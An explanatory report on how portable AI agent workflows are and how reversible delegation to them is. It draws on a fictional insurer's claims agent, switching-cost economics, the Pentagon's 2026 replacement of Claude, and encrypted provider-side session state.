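# Portability of AI agent workflows and the reversibility of delegation

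## What is handed over to an AI agent, and what taking it back requires

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can carry out a task with many steps, such as looking up a record, comparing it with a rule, writing a letter, and then choosing what to do next. Companies, public bodies and private users delegate continuing work to such agents, along with the authority and access the work requires. The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts is the principal. Delegation is reversible when the principal can end it and have another supplier or people continue the work, in acceptable time and at acceptable cost.

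Much of what an agent needs is stored in its supplier's formats and on its supplier's servers. Whether the principal can get it out depends on portability, the ability to move data, definitions or state out of one system and use them in another. Interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together while they are running, does not guarantee portability. For example, an agent may exchange messages with a rival supplier's software, yet its principal may be unable to export anything when the contract ends.

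### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer has handed its small household claims to an agent on a supplier's platform. When a customer reports a freezer full of spoiled food after a power cut, the agent checks the policy, confirms the outage, looks for signs of fraud, works out how much to pay and prepares the payment.

This insurer is fictional, but real ones are close to it. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims under 500 Australian dollars. Seven agents handle the work, from checking coverage to writing an audit summary, and the claim reaches an employee in under five minutes for a decision on payment. Claims that could take four days or more now take a day or a few hours. In January 2026 Allianz brought an outside model supplier into its core business,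 announcing that it was developing custom agents with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for work from intake documents to claims processing in areas such as motor and health insurance.

The fictional insurer's delegated work has eight components, and they lie in different hands. (The runtime, in the table, is the software that runs the agent's loop, calls the model and executes the tools.)

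| Component | What it is for the claims agent | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definition | Instructions, tool descriptions, workflow steps and settings, all written before the agent ran | The insurer wrote it; the supplier's platform often holds the working version |
| Tool connections | Links to the policy database, the weather service and the payment system | The insurer and its other vendors run the systems; the connecting software may be the agent supplier's |
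| Credentials | Keys and tokens that let the agent log in to those systems | The insurer or a vendor issues them; the runtime or an intermediary keeps them |
| Agent memory | Notes from earlier claims, such as a repair firm's habit of billing in two parts | The supplier's platform or a separate memory service, unless the insurer hosts it |
| Session state | Messages, tool calls, results, reasoning and summaries for claims still open | The supplier, where its platform runs the sessions |
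| Logs and test cases | Records of past decisions; sample claims with known right answers | The operator of the runtime has the logs; the insurer has the tests, if it wrote any |
| Model | The language model that reads the claim and chooses each step | Its developer, unless the customer runs a model with openly published weights |
| Staff know-how | How to settle a claim by hand, and how to tell when the agent is wrong | The insurer's employees, as long as they keep in practice |

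Who holds an agent's memory varies. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a count of 21 agent frameworks with memory support, hosted in a managed cloud, on the customer's own servers, or locally. Even a customer that holds the files may find them hard to move. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers build memory into each agent's application logic, so switching frameworks means rewriting that logic or translating improvised files and prompts. Programmers who use several coding agents on one project already have their preferences scattered across tool-specific files. The insurer could hold every note its agent ever made and still be able to use them in only one framework.

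Credentials are different because no one should want to export them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an intermediary keeps the service credentials and the agent never has them. If the insurer runs the intermediary, it can switch agents by changing permissions. If the supplier runs it, the insurer has to find out which systems the agent accessed and issue new credentials for each one.

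It is less clear whether the model belongs on the list. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a lasting agent as its identity, its memory and its "body" (code, prompts, tools, policies and tests), and treat the model, the runtime and the host machine as replaceable. This is encouraging for a customer, because the lasting parts are the ones it can hope to hold. But they define continuity by recorded lineage and authority, and state that their migrations do not establish equivalent behaviour. A new model might apply the words "sudden damage" in an insurance policy more strictly than the old one did, and the insurer would then pay different claims even though it had the same agent by Zhao and Zhao's definition.

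### Four meanings of taking back control

An insurer taking back control may want to stop the agent, recover its work, continue that work elsewhere, or undo its effects. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economics paper, sets out the most explicit requirements for stopping an agent. It examines who should decide whether an account holder may let an automated proxy use privileges the account holder already has. It makes revocability the first component of such a right, because without it delegation starts to look like handing over the account. Under the paper's requirements, revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated execution, and trigger duties to delete data or limit its retention, all without ending the underlying account. The insurer must therefore be able to remove the agent's access to the payment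 system and keep using the system itself. Deletion must be timed carefully, because a supplier that wipes the agent's memory on revocation, before the insurer has a copy, destroys what the insurer needs for recovery.

Pending execution is hard to stop because work that an agent has already queued can continue after the agent is shut down. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which every visible step of the shutdown succeeds. A task places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction. For the insurer, this means that a payment could go out on Monday even though it switched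 the agent off on Friday.

The proposed remedy is to withdraw the agent's authority centrally, put a barrier at each system that could still accept its actions, and account for every message in transit before declaring the shutdown complete. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout does not change it to success. In a small test suite with no live provider, three runs without the barrier let the late transaction through, while both runs that combined the barrier with central withdrawal blocked it. The scheme needs suppliers to cooperate. If a supplier gives the insurer no way to query or block its queues, and no expiry or final receipt, the insurer cannot prove that the agent has stopped.

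Recovery means getting the definition, memory, open claims and logs back in a form that the insurer can read. Continuation asks for more, since a successor has to pick the claims up and settle them. Zhao and Zhao break a migration into six phases:

1. Stop admitting new work and bar the old agent from acting.
2. Save a checkpoint of versions, memory, pending tasks and references to files.
3. Validate the checkpoint, and check that the target has the capabilities the work needs.
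4. Connect the target to its own providers and credentials.
5. Load the saved state and open fresh sessions.
6. Run checks, settle any action whose outcome is unclear, and resume the same tasks.

Stopping the claims agent comes first because two copies with working credentials could pay the same customer twice. The checkpoint need not contain any secrets, because it can refer to them and the target host can supply its own.

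Portability helps with recovery and continuation, but it does little to help stop an agent. Stopping depends on credentials and control over queues. Portability also doesn't return money that the agent paid in error, although the insurer could at least use exported logs to identify whom to contact.

In a very different strand of work, "reversibility" refers to that last problem, undoing effects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses the word for the degree to which a task's effects can be undone. In this sense, a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider are irreversible, while a drafted email or a flag on a database entry is reversible. Under the framework, when a reversible sub-task fails, the system may hand it to another agent automatically, but a failure in an irreversible and critical task should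 lead to immediate termination or go to a human.

Whether an agent's actions can be undone is independent of whether the delegation can be. An employee can discard any letter drafted by an agent that only writes to claimants, yet the insurer may be unable to extract the agent's instructions and memory from the platform that holds them. Conversely, an agent that makes payments that cannot be reversed may run on open software that the insurer could move over a weekend. Tomašev and colleagues discuss replacing an agent under the heading of adaptive coordination. They want the delegator to be able to switch agents in the middle of a task, take into account the overhead and waste this causes, and suggest contracts that name a backup agent in advance. They largely leave open how the backup would get the first agent's memory and half-finished work.

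### Switching costs and lock-in

Economists studied switching costs long before AI agents existed. A switching cost is everything a customer spends or loses by changing supplier, including labour, delay and lost output. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, listed learning costs, transaction costs and "artificial" costs that firms impose, such as discounts for repeat purchases. The insurer could easily face all three, because its staff have learned one supplier's console, a new contract means new legal and security reviews, and a volume discount lapses if half the claims move. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explained that such costs arise when a customer has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. Lock-in occurs when these costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

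*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) observes that when switching costs are high, buyers and sellers are trading a stream of services, but their contracts often cover only the present. After the sale, the seller has market power over the buyer. Sellers foresee this and compete for that power with cheap introductory offers, a pattern the literature calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

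In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly offsets the later overcharge, so the customer loses nothing overall. Farrell and Klemperer think these models are misleading because the pricing distorts how much customers buy and when they switch, and newcomers struggle to win over other firms' existing customers. Firms also spend money on making products incompatible. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit. He acknowledged in 2005 that there was little convincing empirical work on how switching costs affect profits. Models with special assumptions can show switching costs lowering profits, he noted, though the limited laboratory results suggested the opposite. Farrell and Klemperer still favour public policy that promotes compatibility. They also note that lock-in is seldom absolute, so it would be a mistake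 to treat every proprietary format as a trap.

Agents fit this theory well, with two complications. One is that the specific investment grows without anybody deciding to make it. A firm that trains its staff on new software knows it is spending money, whereas an agent's memory accumulates as a by-product of handling claims. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the American think tank New America, describes a "context flywheel" in which an agent becomes harder to leave as it collects more context. An exit estimate the insurer made on the day of signing would therefore be too low two years later.

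The other complication is that the claims agent logs in to services that other firms run, and a successor needs admission to the same services. Zhang and Xu model this as a bargain between the user, the agent provider and the platform that hosts the account. If the platform can exclude automated proxies at will, it can do so after the other two have paid for workflow design and adaptation, so they invest less to begin with. That result held in all 14 variants of their simulations, though the parameter values were illustrative and not estimates from any market. Their distinction between delegation and data portability matters more here, because a platform can let a customer export all its data and still forbid automated operation of the account. The insurer could transfer every file to a new supplier whose agent has no right to log in.

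### What an exit costs, and when it is possible

A simple accounting puts these costs in one place:

exit cost = transfer fees + rebuilding + recertification + output lost in the gap + relearning

Transfer fees are charges for moving data out. Rebuilding means rewriting the agent definition for another platform, reconnecting the tools and translating the memory. Recertification is the testing and approval that a successor needs before it may handle real claims. It is required even if every file arrives intact, because the insurer has approved only the old system. The cost of output lost during the interruption is roughly the number of days it lasts, multiplied by the number of claims a day and by the cost of each delayed claim in overtime, complaints or compensation.

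Employees have to learn how a new agent behaves or, if the work returns to people, recover skills they have stopped using. This relearning is easy to overlook. Tomašev and colleagues connect it with the "paradox of automation", an argument from the 1980s that people who only see the exceptions lose the routine experience they need to handle them. They suggest deliberately sending some tasks to humans, at a small loss of efficiency, to maintain their skills. Project Nemo's rule that an employee makes every payout decision probably helps with this, but approving a finished summary gives less practice than checking coverage from the beginning.

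Delegation is reversible in practice only if recovery fits into the time available and the exit costs less than the loss from staying. That loss includes overpayment, poorer service and added risk over the period that the insurer would otherwise remain. An exit that costs less than staying can still fail if approval takes four months and the supplier has given thirty days' notice. Time is tightest when an outside decision forces the change, as in the Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026.

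The cost condition becomes easier to meet as the supplier gets worse. Almost any exit is worth its cost when the contract is ruinous, but it would be odd to call that delegation comfortably reversible. A prudent insurer would therefore set an acceptable exit cost before signing. The figure matters even if the insurer never leaves, because a supplier that knows the exit cost can overcharge by nearly that amount in total before leaving would save the insurer money. Over a three-year horizon, any reduction in exit cost lowers the most the supplier could safely add to the annual bill by about a third of that reduction.

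Portability reduces some parts of this sum more than others. It directly reduces the work of rebuilding and should shorten the gap, but it has less effect on recertification and may have none on what employees have forgotten. Whether portability is necessary for reversing a delegation, sufficient for it, or neither is therefore an open question. It may not be necessary, because an insurer with a good claims manual and experienced staff could abandon everything on the supplier's servers and start again, at a price. It may not be sufficient either, because a complete export gives the insurer neither a model that behaves the same way nor permission to log in. The answer depends on what happens when organisations try to leave, and on what their suppliers, contracts and laws let them take along.

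## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, which was then the only language model on its classified networks. Removing it took about seven months. Many of the people involved talked to reporters during the work, so the public record is fuller than for most changes of supplier. But it consists of testimony, much of it anonymous, with very few measurements.

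### How the department came to depend on one model

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified use. Claude reached the military through a partnership with Palantir, whose Maven Smart System analyzes intelligence and helps select targets for weapons. By February 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified systems, but Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that none was on classified ones.

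Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It ran on top of existing software and was not connected to any weapon. But a Reuters investigation, carried by Air Force Times in March, found that developers had also built agents to sift large amounts of data. The department therefore had to replace both agents and ordinary software that called a model, and press accounts seldom distinguish the two.

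Pentagon leaders seem to have noticed their dependence on Claude late. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who led the talks with Anthropic, said they noticed it in the weeks after the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether its model had played a part in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the software might fail or refuse in the next operation and that the department had no alternative. He also acknowledged that rival companies had been slower to send engineers to work alongside customers, which was partly why the department had only one approved model.

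### The orders and the deadline

Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to prohibit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier's restrictions could endanger military operations.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

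Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, turned this into detailed instructions on 6 March. Her memo, which CBS News reported first, covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions. She reserved them for mission-critical work with no viable alternative and required any unit requesting one to submit a risk mitigation plan, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

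On 2 April Davies issued a second, nearly identical memo, which restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a copy and found that the one notable change was that Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. An official website for reporting compliance confirmed that the 180 days would now end on 29 September.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for its classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Bloomberg's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that in early March the department began asking 25 "power users" which of several rival models they preferred. But Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).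 On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to bring their systems onto classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

Michael gave the first figure for progress on 10 September, when he told reporters that about 90% had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) applies the figure to classified systems, but Michael's quoted remarks do not make clear whether he was counting systems, users or volume of work. The remaining 10% could be a few trivial installations or the hardest ones to move.

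On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, later than planned. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of that report, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Two months is an overestimate whichever official date is used.

| Instruction | Deadline | Days from the deadline to the BBC's report |
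|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | 27 August | 39 |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 2 September | 33 |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 29 September | 6 |

The day counts are upper limits, because use may have ended before the BBC reported it. The department was more than a month late under Hegseth's order, but at most a few days late under the deadline in force at the end. Most of the overrun is time that Davies added in April, and she did not publicly explain why.

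Anthropic kept the service running during the phase-out, so the department could keep using the old system while it prepared the new one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early March that he did not want forces to lose important tools in the middle of major combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The phase-out therefore did not test the effects of a sudden loss of service, which was Michael's original fear.

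### What had to be replaced

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, and the magazine said it takes minutes. The slow part was reworking everything that staff and contractors had built around Claude.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that Maven contained prompts and workflows developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One of them said that Palantir would have to put in another model and rebuild parts of its software. The Pentagon was the principal, but Palantir, an intermediary, had to do much of the rebuilding. Palantir had a strong incentive to do it, since its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than a billion dollars.

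Staff had also made their own agents. Developers told Reuters that they would lose the agents they had created if they moved to a different supplier's. They did not explain why. The old platform might have no way to export an agent's definition, or the new one might be unable to read it. A different model might give worse answers from the same instructions, or the new platform might not let its users run agents at all. A portable file format would help with only the first two problems.

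Claude Code was in wide use inside the department, and its removal frustrated programmers. Programs written with Claude Code still run without it, though changing them will take longer. A senior official acknowledged the frustration but thought that developers should not have relied on a single tool.

Users also had to relearn which mistakes to look for. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts went badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's errors while its successor made new ones. She expected this risk to be somewhat higher early on. Power users were the most exposed, since they had the most customised workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

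Some work went back to people before any successor was ready. By mid-March, an official told Reuters, staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, which they had previously done with Claude. So at least part of the delegation was reversible, in the sense that people still had the data and could still do the job. The official described the shift as wasteful. Nobody reported how many tasks went back to people, how much longer they took, or whether staff dropped any that were not worth doing by hand.

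### Recertification as a switching cost

A new model has to pass security reviews and obtain approval before it can be used on a classified system. Kahn called software changes in the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. In Klemperer's terms, such an approval is an investment specific to one seller, and the department had to make it again for each successor to Claude. The main burden is the time it takes, so a supplier that obtains approval early has a lead over its rivals regardless of the quality of its model or the openness of its formats. Anthropic had held that lead for more than a year.

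Forecasts of how long the second round would take varied. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems running on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Had Saunders's range applied to the whole phase-out, it would have ended between early and autumn 2027. It took a little over seven months, so the first, vaguer forecast was more accurate.

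Saunders may still be right about certification. He was describing replacing one system with another, whereas the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it, which may have needed a lighter review. The department also runs its own approval process, and its most senior officials were pressing for speed. A private company that needs permission from an outside regulator can't speed up approval in this way. A unit can also stop using Claude without an approved replacement. According to Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said on 20 March, six weeks before the May agreements, that his service would not use Claude in Maven. The October date is therefore evidence only of Claude's removal, not its replacement.

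Officials unveiled GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and said that other models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, cleared for the most sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That took nearly nine months, longer than the whole classified phase-out, even though these models were joining Gemini and had no predecessor's workflows to take over. Contract talks and engineering may account for some of the time, but the delay suggests that getting a new supplier admitted could take most of a year even if the customer had every file in an open format.

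### Whether Maven had really moved

Michael also said in his September statement that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said that Claude remained in use in Maven until shortly before the October report.

Both may be right if they meant different things. Over the summer, Palantir could have installed a new model, made it the default and moved its main workflows to it. An official would reasonably call that a completed transition, even if some people still used Claude for work that nobody had rebuilt. Maven serves many commands, and the Marine Corps decision suggests that they did not all move together. Under Davies's rules, a unit with an exemption could lawfully have kept using Claude after the deadline.

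Less charitably, Michael may have overstated the progress. He had led the dispute with Anthropic and was responsible for showing that the department could manage without it. His word "all" leaves little room for exceptions. But the BBC's sources were anonymous, and people who liked Claude might have exaggerated the importance of a few remaining uses.

On 25 May, Bloomberg still described the military as relying heavily on Claude in Maven. If that was accurate, most of the move happened after that date, and "months ago" on 10 September can mean three and a half months at most. Most likely, the main transfer took place in the summer and some use of Claude continued into September. Michael would then be roughly right about the bulk of the move but wrong about "all". This is an inference from three press reports, and a dated list of Maven deployments would settle it.

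### Satisfied officials, dissatisfied staff

Michael told reporters the transition had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than either. He thought the models had different strengths depending on the mission.

The staff and contractors who spoke to Reuters in March criticized the order to replace Claude. One IT contractor called Claude the best model and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The contractor also said that career IT people hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. Saunders expected a loss of productivity on top of the direct cost.

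These judgements were made six months apart, and the suppliers released new versions in between, so users may have changed their minds for good reason. A model can also easily be faster but less consistent. Deciding the question would require testing old and new models on the same tasks and scoring the results. In the trial, as Bloomberg described it, 25 power users said which models they favoured. Their preferences matter for adoption, but they are weak evidence that a successor does the old work equally well.

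In September, an anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents, connect other software to the portal through a programming interface, or use it inside an email inbox. This often-quoted comparison is one person's estimate. It also does not measure what the department lost by dropping Claude, because GenAI.mil never had Claude, and the dispute ended the plan to add it. The official was comparing a commercial product with a restricted government one, and much of the gap would presumably have existed with any model behind the portal.

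Others evidently could build agents of some kind. In July, the department's GenAI.mil task force was training sailors in Hawaii to do so. Vincent reported in August that ChatGPT's military version came with custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular purposes, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned repeatable chores such as filling out travel forms. Perhaps access varied between offices, or the official meant a more ambitious kind of agent, one that reads incoming mail and acts on other systems. A successor platform that supports only the simpler kind would be unable to run some existing agents, however well their instructions had been preserved.

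### Where the seven months went

Most of the delay in the first two months probably came from having only one approved model. When Hegseth gave his order, no other model was running on the classified networks, so the department had nothing to move the work to. Stanley estimated in mid-March that even a start was more than a month away, and the department signed the agreements only in May, both of which fit this explanation. Michael himself later called relying on one model a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute, because the supplier could also have fallen behind its competitors. He wanted several suppliers on identical terms, which is one form of the general policy of keeping a second supplier.

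The weeks spent on certification can be attributed either to slow approval or to having waited to seek it, and the two overlap too heavily to separate. If a second model had already been approved in February, its certification would not have lengthened the phase-out. Certification is still the most plausible cause of delay after May, given Kahn's description and the slow growth of GenAI.mil. But nobody has published the dates on which the classified replacements entered and passed review, so this explanation rests on forecasts and analogy.

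Staff who expected the order to be withdrawn caused some delay, at least at the start. A chief information officer at one federal agency, which may not have been part of the Pentagon, told Reuters of a plan to go slowly in the hope of a settlement before the deadline. Officials and contractors were asking whether to commit to a new supplier or to leave in a way that would allow a quick return. They had some reason to expect a reversal. In late August a federal judge struck down one of the two legal designations against Anthropic, and on 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the company was "back on the right side". Michael replied the next day that it was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). An appeals court did not uphold the other designation until 25 September, when it ruled by two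 votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

If Michael's 90% is roughly right, most of the work had moved before these late signals, so they cannot have delayed it. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were also slow to replace Claude in March because they were actively using it to create workflows. These workflows added to what they would later have to rebuild, and they might have kept creating them even if they had been certain that the order would stand. Hope of a reprieve and Claude's usefulness would have led staff to behave the same way, and the reporting doesn't show how many days of delay each caused.

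Incompatible formats are the cause with the least evidence. No official or contractor in these accounts complained that a file would not open or that a supplier had refused an export. They described rebuilding software and losing agents. Incompatible formats could explain this, but so could prompts that worked on one model and failed on another. The accounts disagree about when Maven, which had the most elaborate workflows, moved off Claude. If Michael was right that it moved early, something other than rebuilding delayed the last tenth of the transition. If the BBC's sources were right, workflows that nobody had yet rebuilt may have stayed on Claude the longest. Even then, a better export format might have saved little time, since Palantir was rebuilding its own software and could presumably read all of it.

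## Agent sessions that only the original provider can read

Customers of the large model providers now routinely receive data they cannot read, a problem nobody raised in the accounts of the Pentagon's move. When an agent works through a provider's API, the interface that lets a customer's software call a model, some of the session state comes back encrypted and some never leaves the provider's servers. Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) introduces the term "provider-sealed state" for the encrypted part, which the customer holds but only the provider can read. Earendil builds agent tools that compete with the providers' own and would gain from portable sessions, but the providers' documentation supports most of its technical claims.

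### From a transcript to an ID

In the older kind of API, the provider kept no conversation between calls. The customer's software kept the complete transcript and sent all of it with each new message. The customer could also give that transcript to any other model. The second model might not have continued in the same way, but it could read what had happened and take over.

OpenAI's Responses API still allows this, but the customer's software can instead send only the new message and the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI looks up the rest. This requires less code and network traffic, but OpenAI still bills for every earlier message in the chain as input. If the software records only its own messages and the final answers, the customer has no copy of the tool calls and their results, only an ID that no other provider can look up. API Evangelist (2026), a commentator on software interfaces,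 wrote that under Google's similar design, the conversation stops being something the customer owns and replays.

OpenAI and Google store conversations unless the customer opts out, while Anthropic stores them for later turns only if the customer asks. The terms below come from OpenAI, Google's *Interactions API* and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

| API | Held for later turns by default? | How long |
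|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | Yes | At least 30 days, or until deletion if the customer uses a "Conversation" object |
| Google Interactions | Yes | 55 days on the paid tier, 1 day on the free tier |
| Anthropic Messages | No; "message threads" are an optional beta feature | A thread expires 5 minutes after its last request |

Paying Google customers can also choose a storage period of 7, 14 or 28 days, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). Customers of both OpenAI and Google can turn storage off, but Google requires storage for tasks that run in the background, as lengthy agent tasks tend to do.

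These periods matter for slow work even if the customer never wants to switch providers. Suppose a disputed insurance claim stays open for ten weeks and the insurer has kept only the ID of an ordinary stored response. Either provider could have deleted the early part of the conversation by the time the insurer needs it.

A conversation can be stored on a server other than the model provider's. EmbeddedLLM documents a gateway that accepts the same kind of response ID and looks up the conversation in its own database. A customer that runs such a gateway itself gets most of the convenience of server-side storage and keeps the conversation record.

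### Encrypted reasoning and compacted context

Current models write out private reasoning before they answer or use a tool. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that customers pay for this text and that it takes up space in the context window, but that it is not visible through the API. Anthropic also charges for reasoning it does not show. By default, OpenAI returns the reasoning as encrypted items, which the customer's software can store and send back with the next request.

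Anthropic's *Thinking* describes much the same arrangement. Each block of reasoning has a "signature" that contains the full text in encrypted form. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the original. Recent Claude models omit the summary unless the customer asks for it. Google also encrypts its equivalent, according to *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla AI. Mozilla AI has its own interest in the issue because it is building an open-source tool for managing agents.

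Sealed reasoning does not always carry over between models from the same provider. Claude Fable 5.2 can read reasoning blocks from Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, at least on Anthropic's own API and one version of Google's cloud service, so a customer that upgrades from one of those models keeps its earlier reasoning. No other model except Mythos 5.2, the restricted-access counterpart of Fable 5.2, can read Fable 5.2's blocks. A customer that switches from Fable 5.2 to the cheaper Opus 5.5 therefore loses that reasoning while it stays on Opus 5.5.

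Earendil wrote in July that Anthropic advised customers to strip these blocks when they switched models. Anthropic now advises customers to leave them in. It drops any block that the new model cannot read, and its *Preserved thinking* notes that the blocks become readable again if the customer returns to the first model. The request succeeds even when blocks are dropped, so a customer who doesn't check the list of dropped blocks may not notice the loss.

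Beginning with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic has also tied the reasoning of several new models to the account that produced it or to linked accounts. If a contractor runs the insurer's agent under the contractor's own account and the insurer then takes the work in-house, the insurer loses the sealed reasoning even though it uses the same model from the same provider.

Compaction goes further, because it can encrypt material that the customer could previously read. When a long session fills the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, the provider condenses the older part. OpenAI returns the result as an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the developer-forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay word for word, while the encrypted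 item replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

Many of those tool results are the customer's own data, such as a policy record or a repair bill. OpenAI also suggests that customers who resend their own history drop everything before the latest compaction item, which makes requests smaller and faster. Doing so deletes the only readable record unless the software keeps a separate log.

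All of this is technically avoidable. Fireworks AI, which hosts models with openly published weights, returns their reasoning as ordinary text and requires the customer to send it back between tool calls. Its customers get the same continuity and can read what they store.

### Searches and files on the provider's side

When a customer's own software runs a web search, it can log the query, the ranking and the passages it found. With hosted search, the provider runs the search and feeds the text to the model. Earendil found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose the search actions, the citations and sometimes a list of web addresses, but not the complete text the model used. The pages at those addresses can change or vanish, so a successor that has to recheck a disputed figure may be unable to find the evidence behind the first answer.

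OpenAI keeps uploaded files and searchable document collections until the customer deletes them. It discards the contents of containers, the temporary machines in which an agent runs code, when they expire. Another provider cannot open a reference to any of these. This matters least for uploaded files, because the customer normally has the originals. But a spreadsheet that the agent created in a container is lost unless someone downloads it before the container expires.

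### One claim, moved halfway through

In the freezer claim example, the fictional insurer might change provider while the claim is open. Its agent has been using OpenAI's hosted search, containers and compaction.

| Step in the session | What the insurer holds | What a second provider could use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The insurer sends its instructions and a claim for 380 dollars of food | Plain text | All of it |
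| 2. The model suspects, in its reasoning, that one receipt belongs to an earlier claim | An encrypted item | Nothing |
| 3. The agent looks up the policy in the insurer's database | Plain text | All of it |
| 4. Hosted search confirms a nine-hour power cut | The answer and some web addresses | The answer, but not the evidence |
| 5. The agent works out the payout in a container and saves a spreadsheet | A file reference | Nothing, unless the insurer has downloaded the file |
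| 6. The agent asks for a clearer photo of the receipt | Plain text | The request, but not the reason for it |
| 7. OpenAI compacts the session | The input messages and one sealed item | The input messages; the readable parts of steps 3, 4 and 6 only if the insurer logged them separately |

An insurer that logged every step could hand over most of this claim. The successor would have the policy terms, the length of the power cut and the outstanding request. It would have no record of the suspected duplicate, so it might accept a sharper photo of the same receipt and pay. If the insurer had kept only the final messages and a response ID, the successor would have to start almost from the beginning.

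The insurer can easily avoid losing a suspicion like this by instructing the agent to write an ordinary case note whenever it leaves a question open. Anthropic warns that some of its models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply, but listing open questions requires much less than that.

### Earendil's five tests

Earendil's idea of a portable session is fairly modest. The customer exports a transcript, revokes the old provider's credentials, and has a new provider's model continue from the transcript. The new model does not have to produce the same words. Earendil proposes five tests:

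1. Inspection: can the user see what the model saw, what the tools did and what any agents told each other?
2. Export: is the session complete in itself, apart from files that the user can also download?
3. Replay: can other software rebuild a context with the same meaning?
4. Audit: can a person explain afterwards why the system acted as it did?
5. Deletion: can the user find and remove every copy on the provider's servers that the session depends on?

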